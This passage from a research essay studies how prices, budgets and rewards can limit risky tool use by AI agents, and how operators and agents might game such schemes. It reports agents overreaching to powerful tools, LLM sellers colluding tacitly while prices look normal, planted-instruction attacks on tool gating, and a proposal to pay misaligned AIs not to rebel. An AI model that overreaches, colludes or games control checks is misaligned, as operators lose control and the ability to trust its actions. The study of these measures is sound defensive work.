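The operator can also set a budget for the agent and stop its task when the budget runs out. An agent that plans ahead should save its budget for the steps that need it, while one that doesn't will carry on as before until the gate blocks it.

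Finally, the operator can include the cost in the agent's reward, the score that training teaches it to increase. The agent should then choose cheaper actions even when it isn't shown a price, although it may learn a fixed habit rather than how to compare prices.

### Six tools for the same job

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* is the main test of how agents behave when risky tools carry no price. Its benchmark has 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three riskier ones. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database. Automated judges and human reviewers checked that each of the six tools could complete the task alone, so an agent never needs a risky one.

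The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and a second call works. Risky tools always work. The benchmark counts an agent as overreaching if, within five turns, it uses a risky tool while an ordinary one remains untried.

Six of the 11 models overreached in more than 30% of tasks, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures caused much of the overreach. GPT-5.2 chose a risky tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

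Ordinary safety training didn't reliably help. Refusing a harmful request and choosing a modest tool for a harmless one appear to be separate skills. A method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its overreaching rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

### Displaying the cost

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues ran all 544 tasks on eight models with a cost note in each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". Nothing enforced these costs. In other runs, they instructed the models to prefer the least powerful adequate tool, either with or without the costs. As a control, they also tried notes about response times, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect.

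Displayed costs reduced overreaching most for Qwen3.5-397B:

| Information given | Used a risky tool too early | Used a risky tool at any point | Finished without a risky tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Costs | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Instruction and costs | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Showing the costs halved overreaching as the benchmark defines it, but barely changed the share of tasks finished without a risky tool. In one task, the model had to publish an article. Without any signal, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a risky one. When shown the costs, it tried each of the three ordinary tools once before using the same risky tool. When also given the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

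Three other models also mostly delayed using risky tools when they saw costs. Kimi K2.5 was an exception, finishing 14.2% of tasks without a risky tool, up from 5.5%. All eight models finished more tasks without a risky tool when given only the instruction than when shown only the costs. This comparison favours the instruction, though, because the instruction told agents to retry a failed tool, and the benchmark rewards retrying.

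Agents can also avoid risk by failing to complete their tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 82.0% of tasks without a signal and only 45.2% when costs were shown, largely because it started calling tools that didn't exist. The notes about response times also disrupted its work, so the cost itself explains only part of the drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. It rarely took needless risks, but it completed only about a fifth of the tasks.

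The agents didn't need exact prices. When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, two smaller models kept most of their improvement. But the experiment compared displayed costs with hidden ones, so it couldn't show whether agents use a tool less as its cost rises, say from 3 to 9. An operator that relies on a shadow price to keep demand within a budget needs to know that.

### Enforcing a budget

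Showing agents their budget can encourage them to use more of it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a fixed number of tool calls and stopped them when they ran out. Some agents also saw a running count of the calls they had used and had left, with advice on how to use them.

With a budget of 10 calls for each of two tools, agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 8.5 calls in total when they couldn't see the call count and 9.6 when they could. Their accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8%. This is a good result for web searches, because the agents had been stopping too early. The display also included an instruction to "make the best use of the available resources".

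A risk budget is different because the operator would be happy to see some of it unused. Liu and colleagues studied search costs rather than dangerous actions, but their result suggests that an agent might treat its remaining risk budget as something to use up. To discourage this, an operator could show the agent the price of each action but not its remaining balance, or explain that other agents can use whatever is left. This experiment provides no evidence for either remedy.

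Chen tested a budget for risk itself, using the actuarial gate that charges for each action before running it. Three models worked on two database tasks, with five runs for each combination of task, model and gate setting. At a budget of 500 units, the gate blocked every harmful change. Chen then counted how many more charged actions each model proposed after its first refusal:

| Model | Deleting an apparently unused table | Removing old rows |
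|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other, so these results don't show that any of the three models is generally persistent. The averages are also rough, with five runs each. Persistence isn't always bad, since an agent that responds to a refusal by proposing a cheaper, safer change gets the same persistence score as one that repeats the original request.

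When Chen raised the budget to 6,500, enough to delete the table, both GPT models deleted it in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two runs and never proposed the deletion in the other three. Agents can therefore forgo a risky action that their budget covers, but this doesn't show that the price deterred them, because Chen varied the budget and what happened after a refusal, not the charges shown to the models.

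A refused proposal also used none of the budget, so an agent lost nothing by asking again. Under elastic least privilege, by contrast, even refused requests make later ones more expensive. That gives a cost-conscious agent a reason to stop asking, but it could also penalise an honest attempt to find a safer method.

### Putting the cost in the reward

The strongest evidence that agents can learn to economise comes from training. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* trained three small Qwen models in two stages. The models first studied about 2,000 examples of agents reasoning about which tool to use. They then practised on separate tasks for a reward that was mainly:

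- 1 for finishing with ordinary tools alone
- 0.3 for trying every ordinary tool before using a risky one
- −1 for using a risky tool too early
- 0.1 in other cases, such as stopping without a risky tool.

Small penalties for long or inefficient answers reduced these amounts.

Overreaching by Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed. The practice tasks didn't overlap with the benchmark, but they followed the same design, in which ordinary tools failed once and then worked. The models may therefore have learned to retry failed tools more than to avoid power in general.

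Training one of the models on the reward alone, without the examples first, didn't work. Its average reward fell to nearly zero and stayed there. The model rarely found a successful approach that the reward could reinforce.

Training also fixed the penalty in advance. An agent that has learned to avoid a risky tool at one price won't necessarily use it more on a day when its price is low, or less during an outage. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues avoided this problem by training the agents in their simulated buildings on many prices. An operator could try the same with language models, varying the displayed cost from task to task and rewarding the agent for the value of its work minus that cost.

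### Pricing the choice of tools

An operator that can't retrain an agent can apply the price in separate software that decides which tools the agent sees. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call their version risk-aware causal gating. The software plans a route to the goal and chooses the one with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Each low-risk tool adds 0 to a route's total risk, each medium-risk tool adds 1 and each high-risk tool adds 4. The software picks the route with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the total risk, where λ is the risk penalty set by the operator. A one-step route through a high-risk tool scores 1 + 4λ and a four-step route through low-risk tools scores 4, so the software picks the longer route once λ exceeds 0.75. A separate rule hides every medium- or high-risk tool until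 a trusted step, such as confirming an email's recipient, has authorised it.

In simulated attacks, planted instructions succeeded 25% of the time against a similar filter that ignored risk, and never against Iyer and Babu's version. The authorisation rule stopped the attacks, since they failed at every value of λ. The penalty, set by λ, affected how many tasks agents finished. With λ at 0.5, they finished 89% of 182 tasks, because the software sometimes planned a risky shortcut and the rule then hid the tool it needed. With λ at 2, the software planned routes that the rule allowed, and agents finished every task.

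Dangerous calls fell from 25% to zero for each of seven language models. This is encouraging for the filter, but it can't show whether the models would economise, because they never had the chance to choose the hidden tools.

### When a price reads as permission

Prices can also increase the behaviour they are meant to discourage. In "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. Late pickups at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

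Gneezy and Rustichini suggested two explanations for why more parents collected their children late after day-care centres introduced a fine. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them. The second explanation could apply to an agent that feels no guilt. If an agent avoids deleting files because it is unsure what the operator would accept, it might take a charge of 5 units to mean that deleting them is acceptable.

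Small charges don't always backfire. When Ireland began charging 15 cents for plastic shopping bags in 2002, their use fell by more than 90%. Few shoppers had felt guilty about taking a free bag, so there was little moral restraint for the charge to displace.

Parkinson and colleagues partly tested this on language models. When they added costs, agents running on seven of the eight models used risky tools in fewer tasks, even though the costs could have weakened the instruction to avoid powerful tools. For Kimi K2.5, the share of tasks fell from 69.1% to 57.0%. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rose from about 11 to 18 of 544 tasks, a change too small to mean much.

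Unlike the parents, these agents saw a cost but never had to pay it. A closer test would let an agent pay from a budget for an action it normally declines, and later remove the charge. If the agent still kept taking the action, as the parents kept arriving late, the price would have lastingly weakened its restraint. An operator that adds a price should keep the instruction to avoid unnecessary risk until it has run such a test on its own agents.

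### Agents with something to lose

A more ambitious idea is to change how AIs value resources. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Such an AI would prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. The aim is to let companies pay AIs with unintended goals to cooperate, since they would prefer a modest but likely payment to a risky rebellion.

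The suggested formula for the value of wealth *w* is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where a larger α means more caution. With α at 0.01 and *w* in dollars, an AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. Its caution also doesn't depend on how much it already owns, so an agent with a large balance would be no more reckless than one with a small balance.

For a risk budget, this could make penalties after the event more effective. Suppose an agent with $394 in earnings is considering an action that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, in which case it would lose everything. The expected penalty is only $3.94, but under the formula the agent would give up about $41 to avoid the gamble. A penalty that is too small because the agent has little to lose would therefore deter it about ten times as much as the expected loss alone would.

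A risk-averse agent would be cautious about its own resources, not the operator's. If the agent loses nothing by deleting a customer database, risk aversion gives it no reason to hesitate. The operator would have to pay the agent in something it values and deduct the charges for dangerous actions from that pay. However, Forethought warns that an extremely risk-averse AI might steal a small amount it is almost certain to get rather than work for a larger but less certain payment.

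### The four-condition test

Parkinson and colleagues proposed an experiment to separate the effect of information from that of enforcement. It would compare agents given no signal, an instruction, visible costs, or visible costs with an enforced budget. It would measure how often they choose overly powerful tools, how many tasks they complete, and how much extra authority they hold and for how long.

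| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Visible costs work about as well as an enforced budget | Labelling tools is a cheap way to steer agents |
| Only the enforced budget reduces risk | The value lies in enforcement, not in the price signal |
| Visible costs reduce both risk and completed work | Agents avoid costs at the expense of the task |
| Visible costs do no better than an instruction | A price adds little to telling agents what to do |

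The October experiment tested the first three conditions on the tool benchmark, plus costs and instruction combined, but not an enforced budget. With costs alone, the results point towards the last row, but the combination usually reduced the use of risky tools further.

A gate that refuses risky actions will reduce how many agents carry out even if they ignore prices, so the researchers should also count the risky actions that agents propose. A fifth group with an enforced budget but hidden costs would show how much displaying the costs adds to the effect. The benchmark's tasks are also too short to test saving, because an agent has no reason to keep part of its budget when no task follows. Giving it one budget for ten tasks, with the most valuable task last, would show whether it can save.

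## How can strategic agents and operators game the prices?

Anyone who benefits from a lower charge has a reason to make an action look less risky than it is. Careful accounting removes many opportunities to do this, because it can keep the total charge the same however someone divides or labels the work. It doesn't help when the gate can't identify who controls an account, or when the people who pay the charges also supply the data used to set them.

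### Who gains from a lower charge

An operator that buys insurance for its agents wants a smaller bill, and so does a team inside a company when a central gate charges it for risk. Both can read a penalty clause and weigh the penalty against the saving.

An agent working on a task usually has no stake in what it is charged. If the gate blocks a $500 refund, the agent may offer ten $50 coupons simply because they are the next way to satisfy the customer. A later penalty may not affect the agent, so the gate has to set the right charge before the agent acts.

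An outsider who steers an agent, for example through a planted instruction, is spending someone else's budget, so a high price doesn't deter them. A limit still restricts the damage they can do.

Several agents can also accomplish together what the gate would block any one of them from doing alone. They may not need to agree on a plan, since copies of the same model tend to respond alike.

Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, focuses on the operator and lists five manipulations: splitting an action, choosing the safe default after seeing the charge, routing work through separate accounts, benefiting from malformed requests, and misreporting which model is in use. Chen proves that, under suitable contract terms, an operator gains nothing from any of these over following the contract, though the proof needs different assumptions for each manipulation.

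### Splitting an action

Suppose each further unit of risk does more harm than the one before, as with deleting successive backups. The gate might then charge for the rise in *squared* exposure, where exposure is the total risk on the account so far. An action that raises exposure from E to E + x costs

(E + x)² − E²

Ten units taken at once cost 10² − 0² = 100. Taken in two steps of five, they cost 5² − 0² = 25 and then 10² − 5² = 75, which is again 100. The same thing happens with any number of steps. If exposure starts at E₀ and passes through E₁, E₂ and so on up to Eₙ, the charges add up to

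(E₁² − E₀²) + (E₂² − E₁²) + … + (Eₙ² − Eₙ₋₁²) = Eₙ² − E₀²

Each middle term is added once and subtracted once, so only the start and end terms remain. Chen's no-splitting theorem states this for any charge that equals the rise in a fixed function of exposure. If the gate instead squared the size of each action separately, ten one-unit actions would cost 10 in total, compared with 100 for a single ten-unit action.

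The theorem requires the gate to update the total before it prices the next action. It also assumes that the possible loss depends on the account's past actions only through that total. This second assumption fails when the order of actions matters. An agent that reads a customer's records and then emails a stranger may leak the records, while one that sends the email first has disclosed nothing. The gate charges the same for both orders because they end with the same total.

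Chen tested whether splitting a payment could avoid the charge, using a budget of 500 units. The gate refused a $500 refund because its charge of 675 units exceeded the budget, but it allowed ten $50 coupons because each was small enough to be free. Chen then had the gate add up payments to the same customer and charge 1.5 units for every dollar above $50. This raised the total charge for the ten coupons to 675 units, the same as for the single refund.

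Charging for each coupon separately would still let the agent issue seven, worth $350 in total, before the budget ran out. A single $350 refund would have cost the same 450 units, so this isn't really an evasion. But the operator may not want the agent to issue any part of a refused refund, so Chen also has the gate price the whole set of coupons before releasing any of them. This works only if the gate can identify the coupons as a set before the agent issues the first one.

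An agent or operator can also spread actions over time. In a simulation by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, budgets that renewed each period let through 72% of a campaign spread over three periods. A single limit across all three either blocked ordinary work or made no difference.

The gate also needs to charge for what an action does, regardless of the tool's name. In another of Chen's tests, the gate let an agent delete a table through a general-purpose database tool and charged 230 units instead of 1,000. When the gate worked out the effect of each command before pricing it, it charged the full 1,000. Chen's fix covers only the database commands in the test.

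### Separate accounts with one owner

The no-splitting theorem applies only within one account. If an operator takes five units of risk through each of two accounts, each account goes from 0 to 5 and the operator pays 25 on each, or 50 in total. Taking all ten units through one account would cost 100.

Chen's remedy is joint settlement. The gate adds the exposures before applying the formula, so the operator pays (5 + 5)² = 100. The charge is the same however the operator divides the ten units among its accounts, because it depends only on their total.

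The gate can do this only if its records show that the accounts have the same owner. Otherwise the accounts look like two unrelated customers with five units each, and 25 is the correct charge for each. Chen avoids this problem by assuming that the operator cannot escape the joint account through new sessions, related companies or other agents acting for it. Inside one company, the gate can issue every identity itself and make new agents inherit their parent's label. An insurer dealing with contractors and subsidiaries would have to investigate who owns what.

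In Chen's worked example, an operator issues $1,000 of refunds. Each account can refund $100 for free and pays 50 cents per dollar above that, so the operator pays nothing if it splits the refunds equally across ten accounts. Joint settlement charges 50 cents on every dollar, or $500. This stops the evasion but also removes the free allowance, so an honest operator that issues all the refunds through one account pays $500 instead of $450. Applying the old formula to the combined total would also have stopped the evasion and kept the honest operator's charge at $450.

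Joint settlement can also overcharge unrelated work. Suppose two teams each put five units at risk in different systems, and a failure in one doesn't worsen a failure in the other. The right total charge is 50. Joint settlement would charge them 100, which discourages useful work without reflecting any extra harm. The operator therefore has to decide which harms build on each other before deciding which accounts to join.

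### Bidding under several names

False identities can also lower the price in an auction for risk allowances. The truthful VCG auction described earlier assumes that each agent bids under one name. In 2004, Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara analyzed what happens when a bidder can register several names.

Suppose an operator auctions two units of risk. Agent X needs both for a deployment worth $1,000, and one unit alone is worthless to it. Agent Y values the pair at $1,200. If both bid honestly, Y wins and pays $1,000, the value X loses by not getting the units.

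Now suppose Y registers two names, and each bids $800 for one unit. They win because their combined $1,600 beats X's $1,000. Without the first name, X would win and get $1,000 of value. With it, the only other winner is the second name, which reported a value of $800. The first name therefore pays the $200 difference. The second pays the same, so Y pays $400 in total. Y could do this even if its work were worth only $600, and would then displace work worth $1,000.

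The trick depends on X needing both units. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that false names never help in a VCG auction if the other bidders' combined valuation is submodular, meaning an extra unit is worth less to them the more they already have. This was true of agents A, B and C in the earlier examples, so A would gain nothing from a second name there. Software deployments are more like X, because half of the allowance a deployment needs is useless to it.

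An auction can be made immune to false names, but this limits the value it can guarantee. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, no such auction with *m* items can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value, which is a fifth for nine items. Typical results may be much better than this worst case, but checking identities looks like the better solution inside one organisation.

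Checking identities also protects other parts of a market. If every registered agent gets the same number of credits or an equal share of the auction's proceeds, an agent can collect twice by registering under a second name.

### Picking the safe default late

Under Chen's scheme, the charge is the risk of acting minus the risk of the safe default. If an action carries a risk of 100 and the default is to save a draft, which carries no risk, the charge is 100. If the operator could wait for that quote and then name a default with a risk of 80, the charge would fall to 20, although the action would be just as dangerous.

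Chen's contract therefore fixes the defaults in advance, always choosing the option that commits the operator to the least. Later changes in charges then cannot alter the default, which is all the theorem has to show. The theorem assumes that someone has chosen sensible defaults for every case. An operator can still argue for defaults that suit it while negotiating the contract.

I also see a way around the rule, which the theorem doesn't address. An action is free when the safe default is riskier, as with restarting a hospital booking system that is already down. A team could therefore avoid paying for a risky change by letting a problem grow until doing nothing was riskier than the change. Chen's scheme gives no credit for reducing risk, so nobody can build up a budget by causing problems and then fixing them, but someone would still have to review how the problem got so bad.

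### When a failed request is cheaper than a good one

Agents sometimes send requests that the gate can't interpret, for instance because a bracket is missing. If the gate treats each failure as a safe outcome and charges nothing, an unreliable model can cost less to run than a reliable one.

Let V be the value of a successful action, c its average charge, K the cost to the operator of a failed request, and *f* the probability of failure. The operator's expected gain per request is

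(1 − f)(V − c) − fK

Raising *f* by a small amount changes this by c − V − K times that amount. Failure therefore pays when

c > V + K

A failure benefits the operator only if the avoided charge exceeds the lost value plus the cost of failure. If an action is worth $300, its charge is $500 and a failure costs $100, each failure leaves the operator $100 better off than a success.

Chen proposes sending failures to a person and charging a fee of at least c − V − K, which is $100 here. The insurer doesn't know V or K, but a fee equal to the average charge is enough whenever V + K isn't negative. The fee would be in addition to the gate's existing rule for ambiguous requests, which is to reserve the highest charge among the plausible readings.

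The theorem assumes the agent's intended actions are fixed, but an operator could change them. In the example, a successful action costs $200 more than it is worth. An operator that noticed this would do better to stop the agent from proposing such actions, at no cost, than to let requests fail at $100 each. The bigger danger is that failures are mistaken for caution, so an unreliable model builds up a clean record and gets cheaper insurance.

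Chen measured a failure rate of about 36% for one model, Kimi-K2.5. An earlier pilot had found 100%, but in only six runs. Three other models had no such failures. Chen then estimated the operator's incentives using an average charge of about 7,131, treated as dollars. With V at $1,350 and K at $500, the operator would lose $5,782 per request with a reliable model, about $3,900 with one that fails 36% of the time, $500 with one that always fails, and nothing by switching the agent off.

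Failing was profitable in 45 of the 48 combinations of V and K that Chen tried, mainly because the average charge was about five times the loss from a wrong deletion. More accurate charges would remove much of the incentive to fail.

The 36% figure shows that a gate can't ignore failed requests when it compares models. It provides no evidence about motive, because nobody chose Kimi-K2.5 to avoid charges and the model gained nothing by failing. The required test format may have caused the failures. To detect strategic failure, researchers would have to change the fee and see whether operators chose different models or agents failed less often. Chen calculated the effect of a fee but hadn't yet tested one.

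### Declaring a better model

An insurer might charge less for agents that run on a reliable model. The operator then has a reason to declare that model and run a cheaper one. Chen's remedy is a penalty when the agent's record, such as its rate of failed requests or attempted deletions, doesn't fit the declared model. The penalty has to satisfy

penalty ≥ gain from misreporting ÷ probability of detection

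Suppose an operator issues $1,000 in refunds. The charge is 70 cents per dollar for the model it uses and 50 cents for a better one, so claiming to use the better model saves $200. If the insurer detects the lie 30% of the time, the penalty must be at least $667, so that the expected penalty of $200 cancels the gain. When several types of operator could make the same false claim, the penalty has to deter the type with the highest ratio of gain to detection probability. Chen proves that these are the smallest penalties that make honesty at least as good as lying for every operator.

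Any discount on the premium adds to the gain. If declaring the better model also saved $100 on the premium, the gain would be $300 and the minimum penalty $1,000.

The theorem assumes that the insurer has some chance of detecting every profitable lie. No finite penalty can deter a lie that nobody can detect. In the first example, a 1% chance of detection would require a $20,000 penalty, and a small company might go bankrupt before paying it. Chen also assumes that the operator keeps the same model throughout, with any switch counting as a new declaration.

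I think the least realistic assumption is that honest operators are never penalised. The insurer judges from a limited record, and even a reliable model will sometimes have a bad month. If the insurer wrongly penalised 2% of honest operators, honesty would also carry an expected penalty, and the minimum penalty would rise from $667 to $714. A stricter test catches more liars but also penalises more honest operators.

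Inside one organisation, the gate can avoid most of this by connecting agents to their models itself. The organisation then knows which model each agent is calling, although the supplier may change a model without changing its name.

### Hoarding a budget or using it up

A shared budget, unlike separate permissions, gives agents a reason to hoard, because whatever one agent takes is unavailable to the others. An agent that expects to need 10 units this afternoon may reserve them this morning, even if another agent needs them now. If agents can cancel reservations without penalty, they lose nothing by hoarding.

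*False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies a related tactic in auctions, where bidders bid under several names, wait for the result, and then withdraw some of their bids. Preventing this requires stricter rules than preventing the use of false names alone. For a risk budget, the gate could make reservations expire or keep a small part of each cancelled reservation. Either rule would also penalise an honest agent whose task takes longer than expected.

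An outsider who steers an agent may want the budget to run out. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out that even if the budget prevents an attacker from stealing, the attacker may still be able to block everyone else's work. Higher charges make this easier, because each harmful or useless action uses up more of the budget.

Limiting each agent's share of the budget reduces how much colluding agents can transfer. In one simulation, a group of colluding agents split up a large transfer and got $459,000 through under a shared budget. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced this to $200,000, and the fleet's overall limit held against 40 colluding agents. But 20 agents at 5% each can still use up the whole budget. An operator could set aside part of the budget for essential work and block ordinary agents from using it, but this leaves less for everyone on normal days.

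### Can agents collude without an agreement?

Agents that buy allowances gain from a low price. At the price of 5 per unit in the earlier example, A buys 5 units, B buys 3, and together they pay 40. Suppose A and B both claim to want exactly those amounts at any price. The price then only has to reach 3 to keep C out, so A and B pay 24. The allocation doesn't change, and inside one company the missing 16 is only a bookkeeping entry. But the operator now thinks another unit of risk would be worth 3, when it would be worth nearly 5, and may set the wrong budget. VCG doesn't solve this, because its guarantee assumes that agents act separately.

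Most experiments on collusion between language models involve sellers, who gain from *high* prices, but they test the same ability to coordinate. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran simulated markets of four sellers that couldn't communicate. Each seller knew its own results and everyone's recent prices. Lee measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits the sellers captured:

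| Four sellers using | Share of the gap captured |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5-nano | None |

The GPT-5-nano sellers' prices drifted above even the monopoly level, which drove customers away, so these sellers weren't competing harder. Mixing models made no significant difference on average, although a market with one seller of each kind was less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently.

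Collusion can also be fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two sellers told to plan ahead charged about $1.80. When the researchers replaced one of them with a seller told to consider only the current round, the average price fell to $1.62. Lee notes that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, both in economic theory and in laboratory experiments. A market in which many agents need the same type of allowance may therefore be safer than one in which only two do.

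What agents can see also affects the prices they set. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and updated their pricing less often, moved towards competitive prices. An operator could similarly show each agent the current price of risk but not the other agents' bids.

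In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, while pressure to make more profit increased it. Lee also describes an experiment from *Institutional AI* (2026) in which an outside enforcement system reduced collusion but an instruction forbidding collusion did not.

An enforcement system first has to recognise collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) explains that a high price isn't proof, because a cartel also requires that sellers would punish anyone who undercut the others. Reading the agents' reasoning isn't enough either. In an experiment described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

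Agents can also coordinate while their prices look normal. According to *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026), agents built on the same model can do this without exchanging messages, because they respond in the same way to the same public information. An auditor who checked only each agent's average price would miss this. The auditor would have to check whether the agents' bids move together, but bids in a fleet may also do so for innocent reasons, such as an outage that affects every agent.

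Collusion over the price can't raise the fleet's total charges above its budget, because the gate enforces the limit whatever the price is. Collusion to mislabel actions is more dangerous, because it can make the charges too low.

### Do permissions have the same weaknesses?

Permissions share many of these weaknesses, because they also depend on who is acting and how the gate classifies the action.

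| Manipulation | Under permissions | What remains under prices after the remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting an action | Gets around any limit on the size of one action | Harm that depends on order, or that builds up over several budget periods |
| Late choice of default | No equivalent, since nothing depends on the default's risk | Letting a problem grow until the risky remedy is free |
| Separate accounts or false names | Gets around limits set for each account | Accounts whose common owner nobody can identify |
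| Malformed requests | No charge to avoid, but failures can still look like caution | Fees for honest mistakes |
| Misreported model | Works if permission depended on tests of another model | Lies that nobody can detect |
| Using up the budget | Works only if agents share a limit | Many agents that each stay within their share |
| Collusion | No price to influence, but agents can approve each other's requests | Coordination that looks like a normal response to events |

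A complete ban on a type of action is much harder to evade by splitting the action into smaller ones, since even the smallest version is forbidden. Mislabelling can still defeat the ban. If the gate doesn't detect a deletion inside a general-purpose command, neither a ban on deletions nor a charge for them will apply.

Chen acknowledges a sixth opportunity that none of the five remedies covers. The gate sets its margin for error from past cases, and an operator that chooses those cases can choose easy ones. Suppose one deletion in ten causes a loss of $5,000, but the operator submits only records of deletions that went well. The gate will then charge far too little for each deletion, and joint settlement will add up these charges without correcting them. A faulty new model similarly let JPMorgan's traders take more risk. Chen suggests that the contract should require the charges to be set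 from a separate sample of cases that the operator doesn't choose.

Chen stresses that even a contract nobody can game doesn't make agents safe. An operator can report everything honestly and pay every charge while an outsider's instructions steer its agent. The remedies make the charges harder to avoid, but the outsider doesn't pay them.
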